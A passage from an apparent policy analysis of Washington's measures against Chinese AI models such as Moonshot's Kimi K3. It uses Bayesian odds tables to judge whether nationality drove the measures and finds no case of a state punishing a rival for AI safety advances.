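The plan would address some of the stated harms better than others. It would do nothing about hackers, since they don't disclose what software they use. It also wouldn't stop Moonshot from distilling American models or obtaining banned chips, as the White House accused it of doing in July. Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation, but he had an interest in denying that his company's chips had reached the wrong buyers. The plan makes the most sense as a response to fear of dependence. China hawks think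 Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent, according to the Reuters report on the plan, which The Straits Times also carried.

The two chairmen's November report for the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee makes this argument at length, comparing Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that rural phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove that equipment. The comparison exaggerates how hard it is to stop using a Chinese model, since a company can usually switch models without replacing physical equipment. But the committees also claim that Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they once gave away, and Moonshot's licence terms for large hosting companies support this claim. The committees add that ordinary tests may miss security problems in Chinese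 models, which would be a better reason to keep the models out of power stations than to criticise Airbnb publicly for using them.

The public has seen no internal documents about the measures against Chinese models, so we can't apply the test that was most informative about Chile. The House report has a classified annex, which may or may not contain better evidence for its claims.

The administration took risks in some of its responses but not in others. It put its trade truce with Beijing at some risk by restricting remote computing, and China's foreign ministry said the rule broke agreements between the two countries. But it held back DeepSeek's listing to avoid a similar dispute, and designed the disclosure plan to avoid angering American companies or Beijing. It seems to have cared more about chips than about the models already in use.

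Restrictions on Chinese models would help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep customers. But Google opposed restrictions on open-weight models, and Nvidia would lose chip sales under the November rule. Commercial interest probably strengthened the campaign, but American companies disagreed too much for it to be the full explanation.

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how well two of these observations distinguish between two hypotheses. The first is that Washington would have reacted about as strongly to an equally copyable American model. The second is that it would not have, because the model's nationality was decisive. The numbers are my judgments.

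| Observation | Probability if nationality was decisive | Probability if it was not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The August plan exempted open models, including American ones | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The disclosure plan covered only Chinese models | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |

If the two observations are independent once we assume a motive, together they multiply the odds by 5. But both may reflect the same preference for American open models, in which case the second observation's ratio might be only 1.2 and the combined ratio 3. The account of the disclosure plan also comes from unnamed sources, and the administration could have exempted open models in August because it disliked regulation. Someone who takes these doubts seriously might use a combined ratio of 1.5. The next table gives the resulting probability that nationality was decisive.

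| Probability before the evidence | Combined ratio of 1.5 | Combined ratio of 3 | Combined ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 63% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 83% |
| 75% | 82% | 90% | 94% |

The result ranges from 33% to 94% depending on the starting point, though most reasonable starting points put it above half. We can't tell from these observations whether nationality mattered because officials feared Chinese power or because they wanted to protect American companies, since Washington would single out Chinese models in either case.

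The June order against Anthropic had different motives. It followed a specific warning, and officials lifted it once they had agreed on conditions. Both facts support the official concern about hacking, and the main reason to doubt it is the administration's existing quarrel with the company.

### Has any state punished a rival for making AI safer?

A search up to early December 2026 found no case in which a government threatened or sanctioned a foreign laboratory, or cut off its chips, because the laboratory had found a better way to control AI or prevent misuse. It also found no evidence that any government had considered doing so.

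China's draft export controls, which cover some safety tools, come closest to treating safety methods as a strategic asset. But they restrict Chinese developers rather than punish foreign ones for succeeding. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the Commerce Ministry has also promised automatic licences for taking part in international standard-setting, which should make it easier to share some safety work.

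The Pentagon did try to coerce a developer over safety restrictions when it told Anthropic, an American company, to allow all lawful uses of Claude. But it objected to limits on its own use of the model, not to Anthropic's methods for making Claude safer, and it didn't try to stop other companies from copying those methods.

When AI helps defenders, governments have tended to adopt it. On 14 July, two days before Moonshot announced K3, the White House introduced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with the help of AI, checks them and passes them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws get fixed. Gold Eagle counts as domestic investment, step 1 on the response scale.

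The lack of coercion over safety methods suggests that ease of copying alone does not provoke it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because most safety methods so far have been modest improvements that did not harm any rival, and few people outside the field have heard of them.

A larger breakthrough might be less welcome. If a Chinese laboratory found a reliable way to stop very capable AI agents from exceeding their instructions and kept the method secret, China could use agents that American companies considered too dangerous to release. The US government might well try to slow the laboratory down because of the power the method gave China. If the laboratory published the method, American companies could use it too, and the US government would have much less reason to object.
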